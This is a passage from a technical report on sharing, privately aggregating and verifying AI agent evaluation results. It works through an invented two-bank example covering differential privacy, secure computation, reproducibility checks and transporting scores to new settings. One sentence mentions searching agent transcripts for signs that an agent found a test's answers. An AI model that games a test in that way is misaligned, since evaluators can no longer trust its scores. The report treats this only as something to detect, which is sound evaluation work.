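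If the 12 banks didn't trust the operator, each could add noise to its own score before sending it. But each score would need enough noise to hide that bank by itself. With scores clipped to 80–100%, the noise in the average would have a standard deviation of 8.2 points, compared with 2.4 if a trusted operator added noise once. The banks could also redraw their noise, which would make manipulation easier.

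A secure enclave could add the noise without showing the operator the exact score, and attestation would show that the approved program had drawn the noise. However, if Bank A could run the program repeatedly, it could still choose the most flattering result. The enclave should therefore send its first result directly to the registry, or the registry should require a record of every run.

### Proving that the noise was honest

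Cryptography offers a remedy that doesn't depend on special hardware. Biswas and Cormode use commitments, which are like sealed envelopes. A commitment hides a value, but the person who made it cannot later claim that it contained a different one. For a score like Bank A's, their method would work roughly as follows:

1. Bank A picks a long series of secret random bits, each 0 or 1, and sends the registry a commitment to each bit.
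2. The bank and the registry draw a series of public random bits together. For each bit, both pick a number, exchange commitments and then reveal the numbers. The sum of the two numbers determines the bit, so it is random if at least one side picked honestly.
3. Wherever the public bit is 1, Bank A flips its secret bit. It then adds up the resulting bits and uses the total as noise.
4. Bank A publishes the noisy number of passes with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the registry that the calculation is correct without revealing the secret bits.

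Bank A commits to its secret bits before it knows the public ones, so it cannot choose the noise. It never shows the secret bits to the registry, which therefore cannot work out what the noise was.

The number of ones in such a series follows a binomial distribution, and Biswas and Cormode give a formula for how many bits are needed:

ε = 10 × √(ln(2/δ) ÷ number of bits)

δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the main limit does not hold. If δ is 1 in 100,000, an epsilon of 1 requires about 1,220 bits. The noise would then have a standard deviation of 17.5 tasks, or 4.4 points in Bank A's overall score. This is about 12 times the standard deviation of Laplace noise and more than three times the sampling error. The method makes more sense for datasets with many thousands of records, where noise of this size hardly matters.

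*VDDP* (2025), a more recent system, may suit small benchmarks better. It produces proofs for a whole-number version of Laplace noise 50 to 4,000,000 times faster than earlier methods. It also addresses servers that secretly coordinate their noise. For averages such as the one over 12 banks, *An Accurate, Scalable and Verifiable Protocol for Federated Differentially Private Averaging* (2020) combines commitments and zero-knowledge proofs across several parties.

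These proofs can show that a contributor added noise honestly to the number it committed to, but not that the number was true. If Bank A commits to 390 passes when its agent passed only 372, the proof will still be valid, so someone has to check the original test as well.

### Secure computation between firms

The 12 banks could also calculate their average using secure multi-party computation, a group of cryptographic methods for calculating a result from several parties' inputs while keeping those inputs secret. In a simple version, each bank splits its score into random pieces and sends each piece to a different server.

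Suppose Bank A has a score of 93 and Bank C, another invented bank, has a score of 88. They use two servers and drop the thousands from every sum.

| Invented example | Score | Piece for server 1 | Piece for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 93 | 417 | 676 |
| Bank C | 88 | 902 | 186 |
| Total, without the thousands | 181 | 319 | 862 |

Bank A's pieces add up to 1,093, which becomes 93. Each piece looks like a random number, so neither server can learn a bank's score unless the servers combine their pieces. Their totals add up to 1,181, which becomes 181, so the average is 90.5.

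This protects the inputs, but the result may reveal them. Bank A can subtract its own score of 93 from the total of 181 and learn that Bank C scored 88. With 12 banks, no single bank could do this, but 11 banks working together could calculate the twelfth bank's score.

Danish banks have had a working prototype for a harder comparison, designed to help them find the most efficient customers among a large group of heavily indebted farms. It used confidential data from the banks and a consultancy. Two servers ran the secure computation with data on about 2,500 users, and each bank learned only the final benchmarking score. This suggests that firms can use secure computation for real comparisons, but the final score, like the average above, could still reveal something about the underlying data.

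Near and Darais point out that secure computation is usually several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation. The slowdown hardly matters for an average of 12 numbers. They also see promise in combining secure computation with differential privacy, so that the servers add noise before anyone sees the result. The 12 banks would then need no more noise than with a trusted operator, and nobody would see their exact scores.

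### Why a minimum group size is not enough

A common and much simpler rule is to publish an average only if it includes a minimum number of organisations. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes this rule for a platform that compares how well companies manage their AI systems. The paper states that aggregation, anonymisation and minimum sample sizes ensure no single organisation's position is exposed.

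A minimum group size may not protect a bank's score if the platform publishes more than one average. Suppose the minimum is 10 banks, and the average for all 12 banks is 89.00%. Bank A then leaves, and the average for the other 11 is 88.64%. Both groups meet the minimum, but 12 × 89.00 minus 11 × 88.64 is 92.96, which is almost exactly Bank A's score of 93%.

If the operator had added noise at epsilon 1 to each average, with scores clipped to 80–100%, the same subtraction would typically be off by about 40 points. The reader would learn almost nothing about Bank A. The other 11 banks' scores are in both averages, so their total epsilon would be 2.

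| Method | Hides scores from the operator | Limits what published results reveal | Shows that the scores are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum group size | No | Only partly, and subtraction can defeat it | No |
| Secure multi-party computation | Yes, if the servers don't work together | No | No |
| Noise from a trusted operator | No | Yes, up to the privacy budget | No |
| Noise added during secure computation | Yes, if the servers don't work together | Yes, up to the privacy budget | No |

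A minimum group size is still a useful extra precaution, because averages over very small groups need so much noise that they are rarely worth publishing. It should not be the only protection if group membership changes or the operator publishes averages for overlapping groups.

### Judging a privacy claim

A company that sells privacy software may claim that nobody can identify individuals in its customers' data. NIST published its final guidelines for assessing such claims in March 2025. It says there is no simple answer to how much accuracy to give up for privacy, so each organisation has to decide this for each use.

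If a registry operator says only that its scores are "differentially private at epsilon 1", a contributor such as Bank A should ask for more details. The draft by Near and Darais suggests several questions:

- **What does the guarantee protect?** It could be one message, all of a customer's messages or the whole bank. Two guarantees with the same epsilon are not comparable if they protect different things.
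- **Does the epsilon cover all releases?** If it applies to each score separately, the bank needs to know how many scores the operator will publish.
- **Are there exact figures from the same data?** Adding noise to one table does not protect another table without noise.
- **Who can see the original data?** A guarantee for published scores is worthless if an untrustworthy operator holds the exact records or someone steals them.
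- **Who wrote the software?** Computers store numbers with limited precision, and a program that ignores this can leak information through its noise. NIST's draft strongly recommends well-tested software libraries over custom code.

Bank A and Bank B may not need to add noise if they exchange the scores privately. Bank A could give Bank B the exact Spanish result under a contract that limits who sees the scores and what they may do with them. But Bank B might still infer something about individual customers, so Bank A should avoid sending scores for small groups that Bank B doesn't need.

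## Checking whether a shared result can be reproduced

Suppose Bank B now has Bank A's record, with exact scores and a row for each of the 400 tasks. Before relying on the 93% pass rate, Bank B can check it in several ways, ranging from a check that takes almost no effort to repeating the whole test.

### Four checks, from cheapest to dearest

| Check | Cost for Bank A's record (invented) | What it can detect | What it can miss |
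|---|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | Almost nothing | Missing fields, wrong types of data, missing files | A wrong score in a well-formed record |
| Rescoring the stored outputs | A few hours of staff time | Mistakes in scoring and adding up | Outputs from the wrong model or settings |
| Rerunning a random sample | $1,000 | Large errors that affect many tasks | Small errors and rare failures |
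| Full independent rerun | $8,000 | Most errors in how the contributor ran the test | Faults in the benchmark, and mistakes that both testers make |

Schema validation checks whether a record follows the rules of its format. For example, Every Eval Ever's software checks that each field holds the right type of data and that the files named in the record exist.

A recipient can also check the arithmetic. The English and Spanish passes in Bank A's record should add up to 372, and the item-level file should contain the same number of passes. The score should also be possible for the number of tasks. With 40 tasks, for example, the pass rate can be 75% or 77.5%, but not 76%. These checks catch typing errors and faulty conversions, but not a false score with consistent totals.

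To rescore a test, the recipient applies the scoring rule again to the model's stored answers. Nobody has to run the model again, so this costs little if a program can compare the answers with a key. It costs more if a language model does the grading, which is common in automated evaluations according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). On PaperBench, grading is about a seventh of the total cost. A language model may also grade the same answer differently the second time, so a few disagreements don't prove that the original grades were wrong.

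Rescoring shows whether the scores follow from the stored answers, but it can't show which model wrote those answers or recover text that the harness discarded before saving the file.

Rerunning a sample can produce a mismatch if a wrong model version, a broken tool or an unreported setting has a large enough effect, but the mismatch alone doesn't show the recipient which of these caused it. When contributors to Inspect Evals compare their results with published ones, they quite often find differences that they have to investigate. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to researchers not publishing details such as the temperature or the exact service they used.

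In a full independent rerun, another organisation repeats every task on its own systems. If it uses the contributor's software, it will repeat any fault in that software. If it writes its own, it may introduce new differences, and any disagreement between the scores will be harder to explain. It is therefore best to start with the same software and try different software once the scores agree.

Government institutes in the US, UK and Singapore jointly tested the model Llama-3.1 405B on three public benchmarks, including the grade-school maths test GSM8K. NIST describes the exercise as a proof of concept that focused on method and did not aim for new safety findings. Llama-3.1 is an open model, so any tester can download and run the same weights.

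A registry could display the most demanding check each record has passed. Bank B would learn much more from "rescored by a third party" than from "valid", which may only mean that the file has the right format.

### Why honest reruns differ

Different harnesses and settings explain many mismatched scores, but two careful testers can get different results even when they use the same ones.

Much of the variation comes from sampling. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. In theory, this produces the same answer every time.

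In practice, rounding can change the answer even at temperature 0. Many models run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which is so coarse that it has no number between 256 and 258. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. This makes the order of addition important:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the split can depend on how many processors share the work and how many questions they handle at once. A different split slightly changes the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the model may pick a different one, and the rest of its answer may also differ.

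*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measures this effect in 12 set-ups, which combine two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 questions. The probability of the most likely token varied less with larger batches, and the results suggest that it varies more with more processors. A 32-bit format largely removed the problem, but it doubles the memory needed for a model's weights. Bank A's temperature of 0 therefore doesn't guarantee that a rerun will match.

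Companies that host the same open model can also get different outputs from it. They may use different software, compress the weights or handle the end of an answer differently. A tester who switches hosts changes all of these things at once, often without knowing the details.

A host can also replace the model while keeping its name. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, show that item-level results can help to detect such a change. Item response theory is a statistical method from exam research that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question. In its simplest form,

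probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. If a hosted model suddenly fails many questions that it had an 88% chance of passing, it is probably no longer the same model. This check needs good estimates of difficulty. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues based theirs on 192 models and eight safety benchmarks, but Bank A's private tasks have no such history of results, so their difficulty is harder to estimate.

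Agents' results also vary with how long they are allowed to work. OpenAI cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents attacked a simulated computer network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. If someone reruns a test with a smaller budget to save money, the original score could look inflated even if it was correct.

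### Rerunning three models on fourteen benchmarks

Batzner and colleagues investigated several of these causes by rerunning tests that HELM had published. They ran three small open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on fourteen benchmarks that require a single answer to each question, which gave 42 comparisons. They converted the official results and their own to the Every Eval Ever format, matched the questions by hash, and counted how often the two scores for a question were identical.

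The questions matched in 39 of the 42 comparisons. The other three were all for Entity-Matching, the product-matching benchmark whose two runs had no tasks in common. HELM builds a table of product pairs with the data-processing library pandas and draws 1,000 pairs with a fixed random seed. The seed always selects the same row positions, but a newer version of pandas puts the rows in a different order. Batzner and colleagues confirmed the cause by running HELM with both versions. The older version selected the official pairs, and the newer one selected the pairs in their own run. A container digest in the official record would have identified the version of pandas.

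The largest gap among the matched questions was for Pythia on SyntheticReasoning-Natural, a test of logical reasoning. The official answers were all empty and scored zero, while the new ones contained text and sometimes scored above zero. HELM was set to end each answer at the first line break. In the official run, which used the hosting company Together.ai, every answer began with a line break, so HELM removed the whole answer. The new run used Hugging Face's software on a local machine and did not have this problem.

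Schema validation might not have caught this error, because an empty answer can be valid. Rescoring the stored answers would have produced zero again. But a person who looked at a few rows would have noticed that every answer was blank, so reading some outputs is worthwhile before paying for a rerun.

On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the official and new scores agreed for 92.2% of the matched results with Pythia, 92.0% with Vicuna and 92.7% with Falcon. WikiFact uses a temperature of 1, so some disagreement is normal. If a model has a probability p of passing a question each time, two runs agree when both pass or both fail:

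chance of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The rate of agreement between two runs of a model is hard to interpret without knowing how the model's chance of passing varies between questions. A model with a 10% chance of passing every question would get the same result in both runs 82% of the time, while a model that always passes the same 10% of questions and always fails the others would do so 100% of the time, even though both would score about 10%.

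The WikiFact comparison was also slightly uneven. The settings asked for five answers per question, and the new run kept all five, but the official files contain only one. This gave the new run more chances to include a correct answer. Batzner and colleagues consider the 92% consistent with random sampling, but they can't rule out a small effect from software changes.

Smaller disagreements remained on other benchmarks, mostly with Pythia. Some answers had changed even though the questions were the same and the settings did not call for random sampling. The records were not detailed enough to show whether the cause was the copy of the model, the number format or some other part of the software.

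### When organisations report different scores

Batzner and colleagues could trace the largest discrepancies because they had the answers to individual questions. A reader usually has only two published scores. Reuel and colleagues found a gap above the 5% threshold in 51.9% of the groups of scores they could use to compare organisations.

The 51.9% figure depends heavily on what was counted, because it covers only 181 groups. Among the much larger set of all pairs of model and benchmark with more than one reporter, 7.2% exceeded the threshold. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many published scores are wrong.

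The threshold is the same for every benchmark, however many questions it has. For a percentage score, it appears to be a gap of five points. If a model has an 80% chance of passing each question on every run, two honest runs of a 100-question benchmark would differ by more than five points about a third of the time. With 1,000 questions, they would differ by that much about once in 200 comparisons.

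The threshold can also miss real differences. With 10,000 questions, a gap of three points would be more than five standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. A registry could avoid both problems by comparing each gap with its standard error, but many records don't include the number of questions, which is needed to calculate it.

A gap too large to explain by chance may still come from different settings rather than a mistake, so the threshold is most useful for deciding which records to check more closely.

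### A spot check on Bank A

In the invented example, Bank B asks for a check on 100 of Bank A's 400 tasks. Bank A hands over the checksum of its item-level file, so that it can't change the file unnoticed, and Bank B then picks 100 row numbers at random. Bank B isn't allowed to read the customers' messages, so an auditor runs the agent on Bank A's systems.

The agent originally passed 93 of these 100 tasks. In the rerun it passes 88.

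| Invented results | Passed in the rerun | Failed in the rerun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed originally | 85 | 8 | 93 |
| Failed originally | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The auditor can use a paired exact test, which considers only the 11 tasks whose result changed. If nothing but chance was at work, each change was equally likely to go in either direction, like the toss of a coin. The chance of three or fewer heads in 11 tosses is

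(1 + 11 + 55 + 165) ÷ 2,048 = 11.3%

Doubling this probability to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.23, so a split at least this uneven would occur in almost a quarter of honest reruns. Bank B has no reason to reject the record at the usual threshold of 0.05. If ten tasks had changed from pass to fail and only one from fail to pass, the p-value would have been 0.012, and Bank A would have had to explain the difference.

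This result does not confirm the 93%. Abbas and colleagues give two ways to calculate a confidence interval for the difference between two scores on the same tasks. An unpaired interval treats the runs as unrelated. A paired interval uses the difference on each task, so it leaves out variation that comes only from some tasks being harder than others:

standard error = standard deviation of the differences ÷ √(number of tasks)

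| Method (invented example) | Standard error | 95% confidence interval for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 4.1 points | −13.1 to +3.1 points |
| Paired | 3.3 points | −11.5 to +1.5 points |

The paired interval is narrower, but it still includes a fall of 11 points. If Bank B would accept an agent that passes 80% of tasks, this may be good enough. If it needs at least 90%, it should pay for more reruns.

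The auditor should also read the logs of the eight tasks that went from pass to fail. These failures may have a common cause, such as an account lookup that timed out, which the test can't detect because it only counts the changes.

The Spanish score matters most to Bank B, but a random sample of 100 tasks would contain only about ten Spanish ones. Bank B would do better to have the auditor rerun all 40 Spanish tasks and a sample of the English ones, and to analyse the two languages separately.

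### How many tasks to check

There is a simple formula for the size of a check if every wrong entry is easy to recognise. When a share w of the entries is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n entries includes at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − w)ⁿ

If 5% of entries are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Rarer errors require much larger samples.

| Share of entries that are wrong | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
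|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

This works well for rescoring. If an auditor compares 60 stored answers with a fixed key, a wrong score is simply wrong.

It works poorly for reruns, because accurately reported results can change too. In the spot check above, 11% of the results changed. If that rate is normal for Bank A's agent, 60 reruns from a perfectly accurate record would produce between six and seven changes on average, and almost always at least one. If 5% of the entries were wrong, the average would rise only to about nine, so one check can't reliably distinguish that record from an accurate one.

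The direction of the changes helps distinguish recording errors from chance, because chance should produce about as many changes from fail to pass as from pass to fail. But if Bank A had wrongly recorded 5% of its tasks as passes, a paired test on 100 tasks with the same natural variation would detect this only about one time in seven. A rerun of all 400 tasks would detect it only about two times in three.

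The earlier cost calculation for the two banks assumed that a spot check catches 80% of bad records. With 100 tasks and this much variation, a spot check would catch that many only if the recorded score was about 15 points too high. If Bank B worries about smaller errors, it should use a lower detection rate, which makes a spot check less attractive.

Bank A could make later checks more informative by measuring the natural variation itself. Abbas and colleagues suggest running 100 random questions ten times each. From the results, a tester can work out how many runs per question, K, are enough:

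average variance within questions ÷ K should be much smaller than the variance between questions

In the hypothetical check, the 11 changes imply a variance of about 0.055 within tasks and 0.031 between them. With a single run, the agent's randomness therefore adds more variance than the differences between tasks do. Averaging ten runs would cost ten times as much, but would reduce the variance within tasks to 0.0055, about a sixth of the variance between them.

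### Making reruns cheaper

*How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) presents joint work by the UK's AI Security Institute and the EvalEval Coalition, which each supply part of what a reproducible result needs. The institute created Inspect AI, which runs the tests and saves the logs. The coalition's converter for Every Eval Ever turns those logs into shared records, including each task's result where the log contains it.

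The institute's researchers have also looked for ways to reduce reruns. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a program that keeps testing where results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. In an example with 200 questions and ten attempts at each, it cut 57% to 97% of the 2,000 planned attempts and reached equivalent overall conclusions. The program stops less readily when a model almost always fails, because a rare success may be the most important finding. The savings depend on the test's design, and a test with a single attempt per task would have fewer attempts to cut.

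Another option is to choose each question based on the model's earlier answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten questions chosen this way were enough for several safety benchmarks, reducing the cost by 97% to 99%. Ten questions can show whether a hosted model still performs as recorded, but they can't reveal errors in the hundreds of unchecked rows. The method also needs past results from many models, so it suits public benchmarks better than a bank's own tasks.

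### Results that nobody can rerun

Sometimes the recipient cannot reproduce a result, most often because the data is private. An auditor can often do so instead, on the contributor's premises or in a secure enclave, but only until the contributor deletes the data. If Bank A has promised to delete customers' messages after a year, any check has to take place before then. The auditor's report will be the only independent evidence afterwards, so it should state which rows the auditor checked and how many results changed.

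Developers can also retire hosted models. Other organisations can then rescore the stored answers but can't generate new ones. Open models last longer if someone keeps both the weights and the old software. Batzner and colleagues were able to explain the Entity-Matching failure only because they could install the older version of pandas. For a bank choosing a system today, a retired model's score matters mainly as a point of comparison, because the replacement needs its own test.

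Cost is often the obstacle to reproducing an agent's result. At the prices that Batzner and colleagues assumed for an expensive model, a run of 100 million tokens would cost between $500 and $2,500, depending on how many the model reads and how many it writes. Discounts for reused text could lower the cost. A recipient would need many such runs to measure how often the agent succeeds.

The recipient can instead study the transcript, the full log of what the agent did. Reading the transcript of a long run is slow, so evaluators increasingly use language models to summarise and label the agent's behaviour. The labels depend on the model and the categories the evaluator gives it, so two reviewers may reach different conclusions from the same transcript. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that stores the categories in a reusable file and links each label to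 the part of the transcript that supports it. A second reviewer can then repeat the analysis and check individual labels.

One trial of the tool used a test in which a group of agents did AI research and generated almost 13 million tokens. The agents spent most of their effort on routine operations and writing a paper, and showed little sign of developing hypotheses over a sustained period. A final score would not have revealed this. A recipient can also search a transcript for broken tools or signs that an agent found the test's answers, but a single transcript can't show how often the agent would succeed over repeated attempts.

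## Grading trust by similarity of context

If an auditor reran all 400 of Bank A's tasks and the agent passed 372 again, Bank B could be confident that the 93% pass rate was accurate for Bank A. It still wouldn't know how well the agent would do with Bank B's tools and customers. Reruns, attestation and independent auditors help to show whether a result is true in its original setting, but whether it holds in another depends on how the two settings differ.

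People often confuse these questions because they use the word "trust" for both. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2025) surveyed systems that rate the participants in data exchanges, and found that most judge how participants behave but overlook the quality of the data itself. Bank A could therefore have an excellent reputation and still send Bank B a misleading score.

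### Results that did not carry over

A well-known example from medicine is a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It is sold by Epic, a US company that makes software for hospital records. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. They measured an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Epic's figures may still have been correct, because the hospitals had different patients, and part of the gap may have come from different definitions of sepsis.

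A newer case involves the agent benchmark CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents must reproduce results from scientific papers using the papers' code and data. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team ran every model with the same scaffold, CORE-Agent, to compare them fairly. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then tried Claude Code instead, and the team checked the results and describes them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The table also uses a score collected by Batzner and colleagues.

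| Model | Accuracy with CORE-Agent | Accuracy with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

A company that chose between the two Opus models from the CORE-Agent scores, and then used Claude Code, would have picked the worse one.

The fall for Opus 4.1 could be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with a test of 45 tasks, so the fall amounts to four tasks, compared with a rise of 16 for Opus 4.5. But the new scaffold's effects on the two models differ by 44 percentage points, or about three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance.

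The team isn't sure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

The scoring rule also worked less well for the stronger agent. The team wrote the rule when the best agents scored around 20%, and it marked some correct answers as wrong because Opus 4.5 had solved the tasks in unexpected ways. After checking by hand, the team accepted Opus 4.5's answers to eight tasks. They also dropped one task that had become impossible. These changes raised the score from 78% to 95%, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page now lists the benchmark as solved.

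### A procedure for using someone else's result

Bank B can judge whether Bank A's result applies to it in five steps:

1. List the differences between the two settings.
2. Ask which of them could change the outcome, and how.
3. Adjust the score for the differences that it can measure.
4. Give the result less weight because of the differences that remain.
5. Test its own agent, concentrating on whatever is still uncertain.

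For the two banks, the first steps might look like this.

| Feature (invented) | Difference | Could it change the pass rate? | What Bank B can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 10% of Bank A's tasks are in Spanish, and 50% of Bank B's messages | Yes, because the agent does worse in Spanish | Adjust the score |
| Tools and scaffold | Each bank has its own | Yes, in either direction | Test its own agent |
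| Rules | Bank B forbids the agent to discuss loan terms | Yes, for messages about loans | Leave those tasks out and test them separately |
| Model | Same version | Not at present | Check again after every update |
| Branch names | All different | Hardly | Ignore it |

The list is reliable only if the banks describe their own settings accurately, and their descriptions may be careless or false. Filling in the third column also requires knowing how the agent works, and most of the methods below depend on that column being correct.

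### Levels of assurance

Many industries grade trust in a few levels. In identity checks, for example, a level of assurance describes how confident a service can be that people are who they claim to be. Services that face more risk require a higher level.

*Enhancing Trust in Inter-Organisational Data Sharing* (2025), by researchers at a Fraunhofer institute and Fujitsu, applies this idea to shared data. It points out that work on data sharing mostly addresses the provider's fear of losing control, although wrong data harms the recipient. Under the proposal, the data provider makes a claim about its data, an assurance provider can audit the claim, and the recipient decides whether the resulting level is high enough for its purpose. The researchers built a technical demonstration but did not define the levels. They found no agreed meaning of "trustworthy data" on which to base them.

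A proposal for finance is more specific. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from a group that includes MLCommons staff and a former acting head of a US bank regulator, describe a standard document for each AI agent that a financial institution deploys. A Profile applies to one deployment, meaning a particular model version with its scaffold, tools, access rights and environment at a stated time. It claims that the agent works reliably within limits of four kinds:

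- **Autonomy:** how much the agent does without a person, on a scale of five tiers.
- **Domain:** the business task, customers, data and country.
- **Actions:** what the agent may and may not do, from reading data to moving money or creating other agents.
- **Controls:** the safeguards around it, such as spending caps, logs and human approval.

The evidence for the claim has one of three levels. A separate flag shows whether the results are comparable with those of other institutions.

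| Label | Who tests the agent | Where | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, Asserted | Nobody | Nowhere | What the institution believes it has deployed, according to its documents and settings |
| Level 2, Validated | The institution | Its own environment | No critical control failed under the tested conditions |
| Level 3, Verified | A qualified independent assessor | The institution's environment | The same, from an outsider |
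| Benchmarked (flag) | An independent assessor | A shared environment with hidden, changing tasks | A comparison with other institutions under those conditions |

Each of the four parts of the claim has its own level, and the headline level is the lowest of them:

headline level = min(autonomy, domain, actions, controls)

An agent is therefore at Level 1 if its permitted actions have been independently tested but its controls are only documented. This stops an institution from using strong evidence on one point to hide weak evidence on another. A failed safety requirement also blocks the Profile, however good the agent's average performance.

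Comparability is a separate flag because the shared environment that makes results comparable leaves out the bank's own systems. A test in the bank's own environment resembles real use, but no other bank can repeat it exactly. If the flag were a fourth level, readers might conclude that a benchmarked agent had stronger evidence of working safely at its own bank than a verified one.

A Level 3 Profile would give Bank B good reason to believe Bank A's claims about its own agent. The level would be the same however similar the two banks were, so it doesn't measure how well the result transfers to Bank B. Hsu and colleagues accept a vendor's product test as supporting evidence, but not as a substitute for a claim about the deployment. By the same reasoning, Bank B needs its own Profile and can attach Bank A's record as supporting evidence.

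The Profiles are more useful for listing differences. Each result comes with a statement of how closely the test matched real use in its tools, data, policies, access rights, response times and users. The autonomy tiers also reveal a difference that is easy to miss. Suppose both banks require an employee to approve each important action. If Bank B's staff approve everything without reading it, its agent belongs in a higher tier than Bank A's, even if the software settings are identical. Hsu and colleagues suggest checking how long approvals take and how often staff edit or reject a proposal. Testers can also insert harmless mistakes to see whether staff catch them.

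No one has yet shown that the scheme works in practice. The first planned trial will test whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words.

### Adjusting the score for a different mix

Levels can't tell Bank B what pass rate to expect. For language, the banks have enough information to calculate one. Bank B multiplies Bank A's pass rate in each language by that language's share of its own messages:

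0.95 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.85

The agent would therefore have passed about 85% of Bank A's tasks, not 93%, if they had contained Bank B's mix of languages.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the general theory behind such adjustments. They call a finding transportable if researchers can work out what it implies for a new population from the original experiment and observations of that population. Their opening example is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the effect in New York is

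P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over all values of z

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. The asterisk marks New York, and "do" means the experimenters assigned the treatment instead of observing who chose it. For the banks, x is the use of the agent, y is a pass and z is the language.

Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, apply the same reasoning to the accuracy of predictive models. They give each result from the original test a weight:

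weight = share of such cases in the new setting ÷ share in the original test

An English task has a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or 0.56, and a Spanish task has a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5. Each Spanish task therefore counts nine times as much as an English one. Because half of the estimate depends on only 40 tasks, its standard error is 3.5 points, compared with 1.3 for Bank A's overall score, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 92%. Half of any privacy noise in the Spanish score would also carry over into the estimate.

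If there are many features to adjust for, some combinations will have few or no tasks. Steingrimsson and colleagues recommend a statistical model that uses a case's features to estimate the probability that it came from each setting. Each case is then weighted in proportion to the odds that it came from the new setting. Bank B would need only the features of its messages, such as language, topic and length, and would not have to run the agent on any of them.

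The method relies on two conditions. First, every kind of case in the new setting must be possible in the original one. If some of Bank B's customers write in Portuguese, no weighting of English and Spanish tasks will show how the agent handles their messages. Second, cases with the same features must have the same chance of success in both settings. This is doubtful here because Bank B has its own tools and scaffold. The 85% estimates how Bank A's agent would do with Bank B's mix of languages, and Bank B's agent may do better or worse.

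A feature needs to be adjusted for only if the model's error varies with it and its distribution differs in the new setting. Steingrimsson and colleagues call a feature that the error varies with a "prediction error modifier". Bank B's customers may be much younger than Bank A's, but this doesn't affect the overall score if the agent does equally well with every age group.

### When language stands in for something else

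Bank A's record shows that the agent fails more often on Spanish messages, but not that Spanish is the cause. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss this problem with a variation on their example in which nobody recorded the patients' ages in either city. Researchers have only the patients' language skills, which increase with age but have no effect on the treatment. The result from Los Angeles needs adjusting if New Yorkers have better skills because they are older, but not if they are the same age and learned earlier, and the data on skills could look the same in both cases.

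For the banks, suppose that all ten Spanish failures were among 20 requests to send money abroad, and that the agent passed the other 20 Spanish tasks. If only a tenth of Bank B's Spanish messages are about sending money abroad, the expected Spanish pass rate is

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 100% = 95%

If the share is 80%, the expected rate is 60%. The 75% in Bank A's record would be wrong for Bank B in both cases. Item-level results labelled by request type would let Bank B check this, although 20 tasks of each type are too few for a precise answer.

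Pearl and Bareinboim represent such assumptions in a selection diagram. Arrows lead from causes to effects, and a square marks each mechanism that may differ between the populations. If a variable has no square pointing to it, the researcher is assuming that it works the same way in both populations. Bank B would draw one square pointing to the mix of languages and another pointing to the tools. If squares point to every variable, the original experiment provides no information about the new population.

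The diagram also determines whether an adjustment is possible. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure that takes any such diagram and returns a correct formula whenever one exists. But someone has to draw the diagram from knowledge of how the system works, and the answer will be wrong if they leave out a square.

Adjusting for something the agent itself affects is also a mistake. Long conversations may have a lower pass rate, and Bank B's conversations with human staff may be longer than Bank A's with its agent. Bank B shouldn't base its weights on the length of its current conversations, because the agent will change how long they are. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the simple formula fails for variables of this kind, and that the right weights depend on how the treatment, here the agent, changes them.

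### Borrowing results at a discount

Suppose Bank B tests its own agent on 50 tasks, half in each language. The agent passes 24 of the 25 English tasks and 19 of the 25 Spanish ones, 43 in total. These figures are also invented. Fifty tasks are too few for a precise estimate, so Bank B would like to make some use of Bank A's 400.

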